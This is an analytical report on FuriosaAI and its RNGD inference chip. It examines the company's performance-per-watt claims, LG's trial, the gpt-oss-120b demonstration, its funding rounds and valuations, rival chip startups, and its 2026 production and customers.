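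But LG was about halfway through its trial, and its approval would make FuriosaAI worth more. FuriosaAI could also survive without Meta's money. Choo (2025) reported in *AI Chip Startup FuriosaAI Becomes South Korea’s Latest AI Unicorn* that the company had opened its Series C bridge round in the second half of 2024 and that investors wanted more shares than it was selling. It planned to raise more capital and eventually list, according to MT Newswires' *Meta Platforms' Proposed $800 Million Takeover Offer Reportedly Rejected by FuriosaAI* (2025). Meta could also have paid far more if it valued the chip highly, since $800 million was little more than 1% of the $65 billion that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said it might spend in 2025.

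Some South Koreans also saw a national interest in FuriosaAI. Park Youngsun, a former minister for small businesses and startups, had run a program with the British chip designer Arm that let startups such as FuriosaAI build prototypes without paying for licensed circuit designs. In an August 2025 column for The Asia Business Daily, *The Future of Korean AI Semiconductors Shown by FuriosaAI*, she argued that the company's chips could reduce South Korea's dependence on Nvidia. That gives the government a reason to want FuriosaAI to stay independent, but it doesn't make the shares worth more to shareholders.

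For those shareholders, the decision was a gamble on RNGD. If failure would have left their shares worthless, a one-in-three chance that the company would be worth $2.4 billion was worth about as much as Meta's offer, before allowing for dilution and the years of waiting. In March 2025, people outside the company had little evidence that the odds were that good.

### LG's trial

In June 2023, while RNGD was still in development, LG AI Research agreed to test its EXAONE language models on the chip, and FuriosaAI agreed to use LG's feedback in design, development and mass production, according to an LG press release (2023). The two companies also planned to sell RNGD servers with EXAONE to other businesses. LG therefore had some interest in a good test result, though it would also have to pay for the servers and electricity if the chip disappointed.

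The trial lasted seven months according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia chip challenger FuriosaAI scores LG as first major customer*, and about eight according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG EXAONE Adopts FuriosaAI Chip, Signals Shift from GPU*. The second article also reports that LG compared several GPUs and other NPUs. FuriosaAI installed cards in LG's Koreit Tower data center, and the engineers went from one card to two, then four, then a full server of eight. LG tested the 7.8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of EXAONE 3.5. Each had a context window, the amount of text a model can take into account, of either 4,000 or 32,000 tokens.

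FuriosaAI published detailed speeds only for the larger model. On four cards, with one request at a time, the model generated 60 tokens a second with the shorter window and 50 with the longer one, which needs a larger KV cache. Both speeds are much faster than people read.

The model's 32 billion weights take up 64 GB at 16 bits each, which fits on two cards. Using four lets each card read a smaller share of the weights, so the answer comes faster. The four cards' combined bandwidth would allow at most 94 tokens a second at 16 bits, and twice that at 8 bits. LG got between a third and two-thirds of the theoretical limit, depending on the precision, which FuriosaAI didn't give.

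LG approved the chip in July 2025 but did not use it in production until later. Kijeong Jeon, who leads a product unit at LG AI Research, praised the chip's "excellent real-world performance" and said it greatly reduced the total cost of ownership. Bloomberg called the deal FuriosaAI's first major contract, while The Asia Business Daily described the completed work as a proof of concept, with a commercial product to follow. FuriosaAI's announcement did not include the number of cards or the value of the contract.

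### How FuriosaAI got 2.25

The best-known result of the trial is that RNGD delivered 2.25 times as many tokens per second per watt as LG's GPU system. FuriosaAI published only this ratio, so nobody outside the two companies can recalculate it. The company gave no speed or power draw for the GPU system, and it didn't say whether the watts were rated or measured, or whether they covered the cards alone or whole servers. It also left out how many users the systems were serving, which can change either chip's output many times over.

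The announcement didn't name the GPU either. FuriosaAI's post about its July funding round said the comparison was with "legacy GPUs". A later customer story on FuriosaAI's website lists EXAONE's "power efficiency vs. A100" as 2.3 times, which is 2.25 rounded up, so the GPU was almost certainly Nvidia's A100.

The ratio is plausible for that card, since RNGD would have needed only about the same speed to achieve it. Nvidia rates the server version of the A100 at 400 watts, and RNGD is rated at 180, so at equal speed RNGD's performance per watt would be 2.2 times as high. The ratio is nearly the same for whole servers: FuriosaAI allows 3 kilowatts for its eight-card server, and Nvidia rates its own server with eight A100s at up to 6.5. Nvidia also sold a 300-watt A100 that plugs into ordinary servers, and RNGD would have had to be about a third faster than that version to match LG's result.

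A second figure in the announcement is harder to explain and best ignored. FuriosaAI claimed that a rack of RNGD servers could generate 3.75 times as many tokens as a GPU rack under the same power limit. If both racks used all their power, this ratio should match the per-watt figure of 2.25. But a GPU rack may have some power left over that isn't enough for another server. Five RNGD servers use all the power of a 15-kilowatt rack, while two 6.5-kilowatt A100 servers leave 2 kilowatts unused, which would raise the ratio to about 2.6. FuriosaAI must have made some further assumption to reach 3.75. Its *LG CNS deploys RNGD for cloud inference*, from 2026, lowers the rack figure to 3.5 but keeps the per-watt figure at 2.25.

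### What the ratio means against newer GPUs

Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020. Its successor, the H100, beat it in all six tests of an MLPerf round that Gwennap covered in *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores* before H100 systems went on general sale. Blackwell came next, so the A100 was two generations behind by July 2025, and Nvidia's Rubin platform made it three in 2026. The comparison still made sense for LG, which was deciding whether to replace GPUs it already had. A company buying new hardware in 2025 would have been choosing between RNGD and an H100, an H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) or a Blackwell B200.

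Manufacturers' ratings give a rough idea of how RNGD would have compared with those. The table shows each card's memory bandwidth and 8-bit arithmetic rate, the two main limits on its speed, per watt of rated power.

| | Rated power (watts) | Bandwidth per watt (GB/s) | 8-bit operations per second per watt (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB server version | 400 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| H100 | 700 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
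| B200 | 1,000 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| RNGD | 180 | 8.3 | 2.8 |

The H100 has slightly less bandwidth per watt than the A100 but 1.8 times the arithmetic per watt. A chip with 2.25 times the A100's output per watt would therefore have between 1.2 and 2.4 times the H100's. FuriosaAI's own tests fall within that range, at about 1.5 to 2.2 times the H100's output per watt. The same calculation for the B200 gives between 0.8 and 1.4 times, which could mean a modest lead or none.

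This scaling ignores differences in software and in how close each card runs to its rating, but measurements of other chips also show how quickly GPUs improved. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B* compares Nvidia's H200 with AMD's MI355X, a GPU from 2025. When each had to give every user 92 tokens a second, the AMD chip handled 3.9 times as many tokens. It has twice the rated power, so its output per watt was roughly double. A buyer in 2026 should probably expect RNGD to deliver much less than 2.25 times the output per watt of the newest data center GPUs. FuriosaAI's later results against a smaller Nvidia card, the RTX PRO 6000, vary with the test. Its website lists 1.66 times the throughput per kilowatt for RNGD with long texts and 37 tokens a second per user. In *RNGD outperforms RTX Pro 6000 with the latest SDK*, the company calculated that a rack of RNGD cards could serve 2.5 times as many users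 at 30 tokens a second each.

FuriosaAI had claimed a larger advantage before the trial. Data Center Dynamics cited its claim of three times the H100's performance per watt, while DIGITIMES cited a claim of twice. A customer then measured 2.25 times the performance per watt of an older card. In TechTarget's *FuriosaAI to fuel LG Exaone LLM*, Matt Kimball, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, said RNGD seemed to have "scored in its niche area" but posed no threat to Nvidia. He thought it suited jobs with many short requests, such as customer service bots, and expected GPUs to remain useful for extremely large models.

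### gpt-oss-120b on two cards

In September 2025 FuriosaAI ran a much larger model publicly at the opening of OpenAI's Seoul office. The model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters, and OpenAI had released it for anyone to download only weeks earlier. Two RNGD cards generated a token every 5.8 milliseconds, or about 172 a second, according to a company engineer's October account, *Serving gpt-oss-120b at 5.8 ms TPOT with two RNGD cards* (Park, 2025).

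Such a large model can be this fast because it is a mixture of experts. Most of its weights belong to blocks called experts, 128 in each layer, and each token passes through only four of them. The chip has to store all the weights, which takes at least 60 GB with working memory, but it reads only about 5 billion of them per token. This design suits RNGD's compiler badly, because the compiler normally plans every transfer before the model runs, and the weights each token needs are determined only during the run. Park's team modified the compiler to estimate how fast the memory would deliver weights whose addresses weren't yet known, and to start loading each expert as soon as the model selected it.

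The weights also came in MXFP4, a 4-bit number format that didn't exist when FuriosaAI designed RNGD. The engineers wrote software that looks up each pair of 4-bit numbers in a table of 8-bit equivalents, converts these to a more precise format and multiplies them by a scaling factor. The chip does this while it fetches the next weights, so the conversion adds little time. RNGD gets the memory savings of 4-bit weights but, unlike Nvidia's Blackwell chips, can't calculate with them directly.

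A small team got an unfamiliar kind of model, in an unfamiliar format, running at a good speed within weeks, which was useful evidence for a company whose compiler has to keep up with new models. The speed could still be improved. Even at 16 bits per weight, two cards could read 5 billion weights in about 3.4 milliseconds, so at least 40% of the time went on something other than reading weights, such as exchanging data between the cards.

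The demonstration is weak evidence about cost, because the team tuned it to respond as fast as possible to a single user. The team split each layer's calculations across both cards, which shortens the wait, and left for later the option of giving each card different experts, which can serve more people at once. Park reports that each card drew well under 180 watts. At the full 180 watts, the pair would have produced about half a token per joule, whereas a single card had produced 18 per joule running the smaller Llama 3.1 8B for many users. An operator who sells tokens needs the figure for many users, and Park doesn't give one for gpt-oss-120b. For comparison, one H200 in SemiAnalysis' tests gave each user 147 tokens a second while processing 4,482 a second in total, though that total may include the users' prompts.

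A short demonstration also can't show whether the cards run reliably for months or whether the model's answers stay as accurate after the conversion. *gpt-oss*, FuriosaAI's later instructions for customers, uses four cards for the model instead of two, probably to make room for more conversations. NVIDIA says the model fits on a single 80 GB GPU. FuriosaAI called the event a collaboration with OpenAI but announced no order.

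### The Series C bridge round

FuriosaAI closed its bridge round in late July 2025, days after LG's approval. The company raised 170 billion won ($125 million), roughly doubling its total funding to $246 million.

More than 40 institutions took part, according to WowTale. The state-owned Korea Development Bank put in 30 billion won, the most of any investor WowTale lists. The state-controlled Industrial Bank of Korea and its securities and venture arms invested 21 billion, bringing the two banking groups' share to 30% of the money. Among private investors, Keistone Partners paid 20 billion won, PI Partners 13.2 billion and Kakao's investment arm 3 billion. Private equity firms, which usually avoid young companies without profits, contributed about 40 billion. Existing shareholders DSC Investment and IMM Investment bought more shares.

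In its press release, FuriosaAI described itself as "currently valued at $735 million" without specifying that this included the new money. The company converted 170 billion won to $125 million, a rate of 1,360 won to the dollar. At that rate, $735 million is the post-money valuation of 1 trillion won, and the pre-money valuation of 830 billion won is about $610 million. Other dollar figures for the round, such as Chen's $720 million in *FuriosaAI earns unicorn recognition with Series C bridge round* and WowTale's $770 million, are the same 1 trillion won at different exchange rates. Dina (2026), in *FuriosaAI Series D*, compared two post-money figures in writing that the company's value had quadrupled to $2.9 billion.

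The bridge investors valued FuriosaAI at less than Meta had offered. Meta's 1.2 trillion won was 45% above the pre-money valuation, or 20% above the post-money one if all the new shares already existed in March. The gap doesn't mean that FuriosaAI lost value by refusing, because Maeil's estimate of its market value in March, about 800 billion won, was already close to the bridge price. The company had probably agreed that price with investors before Meta's offer became public. It didn't get a higher price after LG's approval. In September 2025 its rival Rebellions raised $250 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup Rebellions Gets Funds at $1.4 Billion Value* (2025), nearly twice FuriosaAI's.

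FuriosaAI planned to spend the money on mass production of RNGD, sales abroad and its next chip, intended for agents and reasoning models. It also hired Jeehoon Kang, a computer scientist at KAIST, to lead work on the compiler, and Youngjin Cho, a former vice president at Samsung Electronics, to run hardware development. The budget was tight, because Paik had expected in 2021 to need more than 100 billion won for the RNGD generation alone, and now 170 billion won had to pay for both mass-producing that chip and starting its successor.

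## January 2026: the report of a $300 million to $500 million round

Bloomberg reported that FuriosaAI wanted to raise $300 million to $500 million in a Series D round before an IPO, up to four times the amount of its bridge round six months earlier. The company had reportedly appointed Morgan Stanley and Mirae Asset Securities as co-advisers. SiliconANGLE covered the story on January 19, 2026, while DigitalToday, a South Korean outlet, dates it to January 20 local time.

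FuriosaAI planned to spend the money on mass-producing RNGD, expanding its business globally and developing a third-generation chip, according to the copy of Bloomberg's story in BusinessWorld. The company was considering a listing as early as 2027 and expected its first mass-produced RNGD chips from TSMC later in January.

### Unnamed sources and missing details

Bloomberg got all of this from people who knew about the plan and asked not to be named because the details weren't public. It attributed the TSMC shipment to only one of them. That was the easiest claim to check, and RNGD did go into mass production that month. FuriosaAI and Morgan Stanley declined to comment, and Bloomberg couldn't immediately reach Mirae Asset. SiliconANGLE, DigitalToday and Verdict relied on Bloomberg, so their articles don't confirm the news independently.

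KoreaTechDesk, an English-language site about South Korean startups, provided better confirmation on January 25. It cited several investment banking sources for a round of up to $500 million, or about 740 billion won. It also quoted a FuriosaAI spokesperson on why the company wanted the money then: "Mass production and new product development both rely on precise timing." Within a week, the company was openly discussing the round, though not the amount.

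Bloomberg's story didn't give a valuation, a stock exchange for the listing or a lead investor, the one that negotiates the terms and usually invests the most. KoreaTechDesk describes Morgan Stanley and Mirae Asset Securities as leading the round, meaning that they were arranging it, Morgan Stanley abroad and Mirae in South Korea. It also reports that the company hadn't chosen an exchange and that Nasdaq was possible.

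In January 2026, FuriosaAI had set a target for its Series D and hired two banks, but no investor had publicly committed any money. The spokesperson said that most of the company's existing backers were financial investors, and that it was also talking to strategic investors in the US, Asia and the Middle East. Strategic investors are companies that want something besides a return on their shares, such as a supply of chips or a customer for their own products.

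Those buyers would also have to look closely at the product claims. Bloomberg repeated FuriosaAI's figure of 2.25 times the performance per watt of "traditional" GPUs. The comparison was with the old A100, but a reader could easily take "traditional" to mean the GPUs on sale at the time.

### How the plan grew

Bloomberg had reported on the Series D earlier, when FuriosaAI was asking global banks for proposals to arrange it. The company then wanted more than $300 million and hoped to attract more international investors, according to AllMind AI's undated summary, *Korea’s FuriosaAI Plans $300 Million Funding Round Ahead of IPO*. Bloomberg's story must have appeared before January 19, because FuriosaAI had chosen its banks by then. It probably appeared after July 2025, since a company would normally finish its Series C before starting to sell a Series D.

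The first story gave $300 million as the minimum for the whole plan, while the second gave it as the bottom of a range. Bloomberg did not explain the new upper figure of $500 million. The company eventually raised more than that, $620 million, according to Dina.

The size of the round already implied a much higher valuation than the last one. At FuriosaAI's $735 million valuation after the bridge round, new investors would have received 29% of the company for $300 million or 40% for $500 million. Few founders would accept that much dilution just before a listing. To raise $500 million and give up only 20%, the company needed a pre-money valuation of $2 billion, nearly three times the old one.

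Industry officials estimated a similar valuation, which KoreaTechDesk reports as about 3 trillion won, or $2.3 billion. But the same article equates $500 million with 740 billion won, and at that rate 3 trillion won is about $2.0 billion. The article doesn't specify whether the estimate included the new money. If it did, $500 million would have bought about 25% of the company instead of 20%.

A valuation of 3 trillion won would be more than 500 times FuriosaAI's 2025 revenue of 5.7 billion won. That price only makes sense as a bet on later sales. KoreaTechDesk reported that FuriosaAI expected to deliver 20,000 chips to customers in 2026.

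### What the money could buy

FuriosaAI had raised $246 million in total over the previous eight years, and it now wanted 1.2 to 2 times that amount in one round. The round equaled $15,000 to $25,000 for each of the 20,000 cards planned for 2026. The parts for each card should cost far less. The prices FuriosaAI pays TSMC and SK Hynix aren't public, so the calculation below uses round, assumed prices and gives only an order of magnitude.

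Each card has 48 GB of HBM, so 20,000 cards need 960,000 GB, which would cost about $19 million at an assumed $20 per GB. RNGD is a large chip, and a wafer might yield 50 that work. FuriosaAI would then need 400 wafers, which would cost $8 million at an assumed $20,000 each. The memory and wafers together would cost about $27 million, less than a tenth of the $300 million at the low end of the range.

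The actual cost would be higher, because FuriosaAI would also have to pay for packaging, circuit boards, testing and cards that fail, and memory was getting scarcer. Even if all this tripled the total, the first year's cards would cost about $80 million, roughly two-thirds of what the bridge round had brought in.

Most of the new money was therefore probably meant for cards beyond the first 20,000 and for the third-generation chip. Chips for delivery in 2027 have to be ordered and partly paid for in 2026, and at the assumed prices the wafers and memory for 200,000 cards would cost about $270 million. The third-generation chip was the other large expense, since a successor on a newer manufacturing process would normally cost considerably more to design than RNGD had. If RNGD sold badly, FuriosaAI could cut its orders for more cards fairly quickly, but cutting the third chip would be harder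 because without a successor the company would soon have nothing competitive to sell.

### What rivals were raising

Investors were putting large sums into other inference chip companies at the same time. The table lists the main private rounds around the date of Bloomberg's report.

| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | September 2025 | $750 million raised | $6.9 billion, post-money |
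| Rebellions | September 2025 | $250 million raised | $1.4 billion |
| d-Matrix | November 2025 | $275 million raised | $2 billion |
| Etched | by January 2026 | $500 million round | – |
| Cerebras | January 2026 | about $1 billion sought | $22 billion, pre-money |
| FuriosaAI | January 2026 | $300–500 million sought | – |
| SambaNova | January 2026 | $300–500 million sought | – |

Cerebras, an American AI chip company, had the steepest rise in valuation. It had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $8.1 billion about three and a half months earlier, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025). Bloomberg's *Cerebras in Discussions to Raise Funds at $22 Billion Valuation* (2026), citing one unnamed person, reported talks at $22 billion, 2.7 times as high. That was about 107 times Cerebras's revenue of $206 million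 in the year to June 2024, an already outdated figure. The multiple was high, but only a fifth of the one implied by FuriosaAI's 3 trillion won valuation.

The American startup d-Matrix is a closer match for FuriosaAI. It was founded in 2019, designs inference accelerators and planned to spend its new funding on making and distributing more hardware and hiring customer support staff, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed D-Matrix Hits $2 Billion Value as Qatar Invests* (2025). The round brought its total funding to $450 million, less than FuriosaAI hoped to raise in a single round. Its investors included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and two Singaporean state investors, and FuriosaAI was seeking similar investors in Asia and the Middle East. Mirae Asset, whose securities arm was now advising FuriosaAI, had also invested in d-Matrix.

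In South Korea, investors could compare FuriosaAI with Rebellions, which was valued at $1.4 billion (about 1.9 trillion won) in September. The estimate of 3 trillion won would have put FuriosaAI well ahead. Rebellions caught up in March 2026, when its pre-IPO round valued it at about $2.34 billion, according to Telecomlive's *South Korean AI chip startup Rebellions raises $400 million ahead of IPO*, which cites CNBC.

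SambaNova, a Californian chip company, was seeking the same amount as FuriosaAI but was in a weaker position. It turned to investors only after talks about a sale to Intel had stalled, according to Bloomberg's *SambaNova Said to Seek Funding After Intel Takeover Talks Stall* (2026). The story appeared on January 21, two days after the one about FuriosaAI, so the two companies may well have been approaching some of the same investors. SambaNova was looking for money mainly from technology companies and chip makers. Intel, whose chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, is also SambaNova's chairman, was considering investing more.

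### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Groq's valuation in its September round soon looked low. On December 24, 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia had licensed its inference technology and that its founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff would move to Nvidia. The license is non-exclusive, so Groq can license the technology to others. Groq stayed independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and kept running its cloud service.

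Groq didn't announce a price, but a person involved in the deal told The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia had agreed to pay about $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's September valuation. It wasn't clear whether this included later payments tied to the performance of the people who moved to Nvidia. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the valuation was based on the price of shares in the whole company, while Nvidia paid for a license and a team. Still, investors in other chip startups could now cite the $20 billion figure.

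Executives at those startups took the deal as proof of demand. "Finally, the market recognizes it," d-Matrix's chief executive, Sid Sheth, told Goldman (2026), in *After Nvidia’s Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups*. Andrew Feldman, who runs Cerebras, wrote that the belief that Nvidia's GPUs were all anyone needed had protected the company from startups, and that the deal had ended this. He thought inference was splitting into several markets, including one where customers would pay for speed that GPUs couldn't provide. Both men had shares to sell at a higher price, and reports of Cerebras's $22 billion round came out about a week later.

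Their view has some logic. Nvidia knows more about what inference customers want than almost anyone, and it had been telling them that GPUs were excellent for inference. Karl Freund, an analyst at Cambrian-AI Research, suspected that Nvidia wasn't persuading customers of this as well as it had hoped, or that it had seen value in chips that rely on built-in memory, like Groq's and d-Matrix's.

Freund also offered a less flattering explanation in *Nvidia's Groq bet shows that the economics of AI chip-building are still unsettled* (Goldman, 2025). He compared the deal to Meta's purchase of Instagram, saying that Meta didn't think Facebook was bad but wanted to keep an alternative from competing with it. On this reading, Nvidia paid to remove a rival and to hedge against being wrong about GPUs. That is possible even though the license is non-exclusive, because any other company that licensed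 Groq's designs would have to develop them without the engineers who had left for Nvidia.

Both readings imply that the rival's design had a future, since Nvidia would hardly pay billions to remove a rival whose design had none. They differ on what the deal means for the remaining startups. If customers want alternatives to GPUs, those startups should be able to sell them, but they face a stronger competitor if Nvidia absorbs the best alternative and sells it with its own software and sales force, as it has since begun to do in Vera Rubin.

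Matt Murphy, a partner at the venture firm Menlo Ventures, doubted that the deal would help every inference chip startup equally. He told Goldman it was hard to separate companies with "something significant" from those rising with the market. SambaNova's case supports his caution. In early January Goldman listed it among the startups whose position the deal had strengthened, and noted that Intel had reportedly signed a preliminary agreement to buy it. Less than three weeks later, the talks had stalled.

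The Groq deal was encouraging for FuriosaAI but not very direct evidence. It affected valuations partly through the hope that another large company would buy the next startup, and Paik had already turned down Meta. The chips also have different strengths. Groq's keeps its data in SRAM and follows a fixed schedule, which makes it very fast at producing one user's answer, according to Tom's Hardware. RNGD has to read a model's weights from slower HBM and sells mainly on low power use, so a high price for Groq's speed didn't show that customers would pay a startup for efficiency.

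## 2026: RNGD in production, its customers and its supply

FuriosaAI received its first 4,000 mass-produced RNGD cards in January 2026, according to StorageNewsletter's *RNGD Enters Mass Production* (2026), a copy of the company's announcement. TSMC made the chips, and the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS mounted them on cards. The announcement describes a delivery from the suppliers to FuriosaAI, although Peddie writes in *The proof is in the shipping* that FuriosaAI had shipped 4,000 accelerators. FuriosaAI still had to find buyers for the cards. At that point it had mentioned one new order, from an affiliate of a South Korean conglomerate in early January, according to Digital Today's *FuriosaAI begins mass production of second generation AI chip RNGD*. The company named neither the buyer nor the quantity.

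### From 4,000 cards to 40,000

KoreaTechDesk reported that in February FuriosaAI was making about 1,000 cards a month and planned to reach 2,000 to 3,000 a month by the end of the year. Its target for 2026 was 20,000 cards, which it could meet only if output grew as planned. At a constant 1,000 a month, the first 4,000 cards plus eleven more months of production total 15,000. If output rises steadily to 2,000 a month by December, the total is about 20,500.

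FuriosaAI's production plan for 2027 first became public in July, when 이 (2026) reported in *퓨리오사AI, NPU 내년 '4만장' 2배 증산…엔비디아 독점에 도전* that the company would make 40,000 to 50,000 cards and had brought the increase forward because of demand. At the end of July, the company described 20,000 chips as "on track for delivery" in 2026. In its October funding announcement, which Design & Reuse reproduced, it said it expected to produce 20,000 in 2026 and planned more than 40,000 for 2027.

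권 (2026), in *에퀴닉스·퓨리오사AI, 유럽 소버린 AI 노린다*, quotes a FuriosaAI product manager as saying that the company would make 100,000 cards a month through 2027. This is almost certainly a slip or a misquotation, because 1.2 million cards a year would be at least 24 times as many as any other account gives for 2027.

These numbers don't measure sales. FuriosaAI hasn't disclosed how many cards customers have bought, and the only delivery with a stated size is the first one, which the company received from its suppliers. According to 이 (2026), in *엔비디아 독주에도 기회 있다*, Paik told a conference in Seoul on October 22, 2026 that demand far exceeded supply and that he expected to sell everything the company made, but he didn't say it had all been ordered.

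### Who uses the cards

The table shows what each customer or partner had done with RNGD by late 2026. ASUS isn't in it because it supplies FuriosaAI and hasn't announced any purchase.

| Customer or partner | Use of RNGD | Status | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG | Runs its EXAONE models | Commercial use | Undisclosed |
| Samsung SDS | Rents cards to cloud customers | Paid service since July 2026 | Undisclosed |
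| Upstage and AXZ | Search summaries on Daum | Live service on FuriosaAI's servers | Undisclosed |
| I/ONX and Velox | Data center in Stockholm | Announced plan, from early 2027 | 1,800, later over 8,800 |
| Equinix | Houses FuriosaAI's servers in Lisbon | Trials by European companies | Undisclosed |
| SysOne | Sells to South Korean public bodies | Distribution agreement | None announced |

In July 2026, a year after LG's AI laboratory approved the chip, 이 reported that tests with EXAONE were complete but that RNGD was not yet used in actual services. 권 (2026) reported in *퓨리오사AI, 싱가포르 법인 설립…RNGD 아태 공략 본격화* that by September RNGD was running commercial services at LG AI Research and Samsung SDS. FuriosaAI's October announcement also said that LG Group was running its EXAONE deployments on RNGD. So LG is a real customer, though nobody has published which services use the cards or how much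 traffic they handle.

LG also resells the chip. According to FuriosaAI (2026), LG's telecom company, LG U+, launched a server in March that combines RNGD cards with EXAONE 4.0 and LG's software platform for businesses. Neither company named any buyers.

LG has also tried larger models. FuriosaAI's product page for the chip, *Furiosa RNGD PCIe Card*, lists five EXAONE models that LG has validated on RNGD, the largest of which has 236 billion parameters and runs on four cards. Four cards have 192 GB of memory, too little for that model at 8 bits per weight, so it must run at roughly 4. Validation shows that a model works on the hardware, but doesn't mean that LG will serve it that way.

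Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, began renting out RNGD cards on July 20, 2026, after ten months of joint work, according to FuriosaAI (2026). Customers can rent one, two, four or eight cards. To offer this, Samsung SDS had to virtualize the server, using software to divide one machine among several customers and keep their work separate. The cards are in the company's data center in Dongtan, south of Seoul, according to ServerNews' *Samsung запустила в Южной Корее NPUaaS на базе ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI RNGD* (2026).

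A rental service lets companies try the chip for a small sum, which could help FuriosaAI a great deal because few engineers know its software. The service is weaker evidence of sales, because neither company has said how many cards Samsung SDS installed, whether it bought them or shares the rental income, or how many customers have signed up. If Samsung SDS bought the cards, FuriosaAI has been paid whether or not anyone rents them, but further orders will depend on use. Samsung SDS also intends to offer RNGD to public agencies through a separate secure cloud and to use it for its own AI services, including those for other Samsung companies.

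**Upstage and Daum.** The best-documented live service on RNGD is an AI search feature on Daum, a South Korean web portal operated by AXZ. When a user enters a query, Solar, a language model from the startup Upstage, writes a summary with links to its sources. The service generates about 500 million tokens a day, according to FuriosaAI's *Furiosa RNGD powers AI-generated overviews for millions of users on Daum* (2026).

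Half a billion tokens a day averages about 5,800 a second. In FuriosaAI's own tests, four cards running Qwen3-32B for 64 users produce about 1,500 tokens a second. At that speed, about 16 cards could handle Daum's average load, and about 80 could handle a peak five times as high. Solar may run faster or slower than Qwen3-32B, and search summaries require reading a lot of text, so the true number could be a few times larger. Even so, Daum would likely need only tens or low hundreds of the 20,000 cards.

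The service was running in FuriosaAI's own data center facilities when the company announced it, and was to move to Samsung SDS later. FuriosaAI therefore probably still owned the cards and was selling computing time to Upstage or AXZ, if it was charging at all. The service shows that RNGD can handle live public queries under changing traffic, which a benchmark run can't show. FuriosaAI says engineers from both companies moved Solar to the chip within days without changing the model's code.

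The same announcement describes the throughput as on par with Nvidia's H200, but gives neither a speed nor a number of cards. The comparison can't be between one RNGD card and one H200, at least when the chips are generating text for many users, because even the older H100 reads its memory more than twice as fast as RNGD, and the H200 is faster still.

The customer announcement with by far the most RNGD cards came in August 2026, for a 15-megawatt data center that the developer Velox is building in Stockholm (FuriosaAI, 2026). I/ONX HPC, an American company that assembles AI systems, plans to install 1,800 cards in the first phase, which is due to open in early 2027 with 2 megawatts of capacity. More than 7,000 would follow in later phases.

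The first phase equals 9% of FuriosaAI's planned output for 2026. The full 8,800 cards equal 44%, but most of them would be delivered in 2027 or later. The first phase equals 4.5% of the 40,000 cards planned for 2027, and the whole project equals 22%.

The cards would use only part of the building's power. Based on the power rating of FuriosaAI's eight-card server, 1,800 cards need about 0.7 megawatts, a third of the first phase's capacity, and 8,800 cards need 3.3 megawatts of the eventual 15. GPUs alongside them will handle training and other work.

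FuriosaAI told South Korean media that it "will supply" more than 8,800 cards. In its English announcement, it described a "project framework" under which I/ONX "plans to deploy" them, and listed technical validation, software integration and supply planning among the work still to do. Velox develops and runs the building, I/ONX assembles the systems, and customers will rent the finished infrastructure. I/ONX is the most likely buyer of the cards, but the announcement doesn't identify who pays, and it includes no purchase order, price, deposit or explanation of how I/ONX would finance thousands of accelerators. Until one of those appears, the later 7,000 cards are best treated as an option that depends on the first phase filling with customers.

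Construction may also be running late. Data Center Map's *Velox DCI Stockholm* lists groundbreaking as scheduled for early 2026, but FuriosaAI wrote in August that Velox had "recently" broken ground. The opening date hasn't changed.

In July, FuriosaAI began installing servers in a Lisbon data center owned by Equinix, a global data center company. The Next Web's *South Korea’s FuriosaAI brings its Nvidia-challenger chips to Europe* called this the company's first move into Europe. FuriosaAI rents the space, and Equinix hasn't bought any of its chips. FuriosaAI's product manager said in September that the company needed somewhere to run trials with customers. The servers let European companies evaluate the hardware, according to FuriosaAI (2026), which has an office in the city.

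The company chose Europe before the Americas because it expects European banks, insurers and governments to want AI systems under their own control, given the EU's rules on data and AI. If the trials succeed, it plans to run some services from Lisbon itself, then introduce the hardware to cloud companies and repeat the process in the Americas and Southeast Asia. It opened a Singapore subsidiary in September to handle sales and technical support there.

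SysOne, a South Korean IT infrastructure company, signed an agreement in early 2026 to distribute RNGD cards and servers to government institutions. Such an agreement doesn't commit any agency to buy them. Public-sector demand seems to have been slow for the whole industry. At the October conference, a representative of Rebellions was still calling for more chances to demonstrate South Korean chips in the public sector.

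### Why a 180-watt card needs 375 watts

FuriosaAI advertises RNGD as a 180-watt card. Its eight-card server is rated at 3 kilowatts on the datasheet, and the cards account for 1.44 kilowatts, or less than half. The rest powers the CPUs that run the operating system and supply the cards with data, along with memory, storage, network adapters and fans, or is lost in the power supplies. Some of it may be headroom, since operators have to plan for the most a server could draw.

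A data center therefore has to set aside 375 watts per card. That weakens RNGD's power advantage, because a GPU server has similar overheads but its chips draw more power. Nvidia rates the server version of the RTX PRO 6000 at up to 600 watts, 3.3 times as much as RNGD. FuriosaAI puts an eight-card server with those GPUs at 6.5 or 6.6 kilowatts, only about 2.2 times as much as its own server.

The datasheet claims that five RNGD servers in a 15-kilowatt rack generate 3.5 times as many tokens as a single server with Nvidia's H100s. The rack has 40 cards and the H100 server has eight, so each RNGD card would deliver about 70% of an H100's output. That is a respectable result for a chip with a quarter of the rated power, but the rack's 3.5-fold advantage comes from having more cards.

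### Against the RTX PRO 6000

In its October funding announcement, FuriosaAI claimed that RNGD matches the throughput of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 with the same number of cards and serves twice as many users per kilowatt. Peddie (2026), in *FuriosaAI raises $620 million for RNGD*, pointed out that the announcement doesn't specify the model, batch size, numerical precision or latency target. He advised buyers to treat the figures as vendor claims until independent tests confirm them.

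FuriosaAI's website gives most of these missing details. The product page reports two tests of Qwen3-32B at 8-bit precision, one with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each and the other with 31,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. The tests compared four RNGD cards running FuriosaAI's own software with four Nvidia cards running vLLM. The page has no single latency target because it plots output against the speed each user gets.

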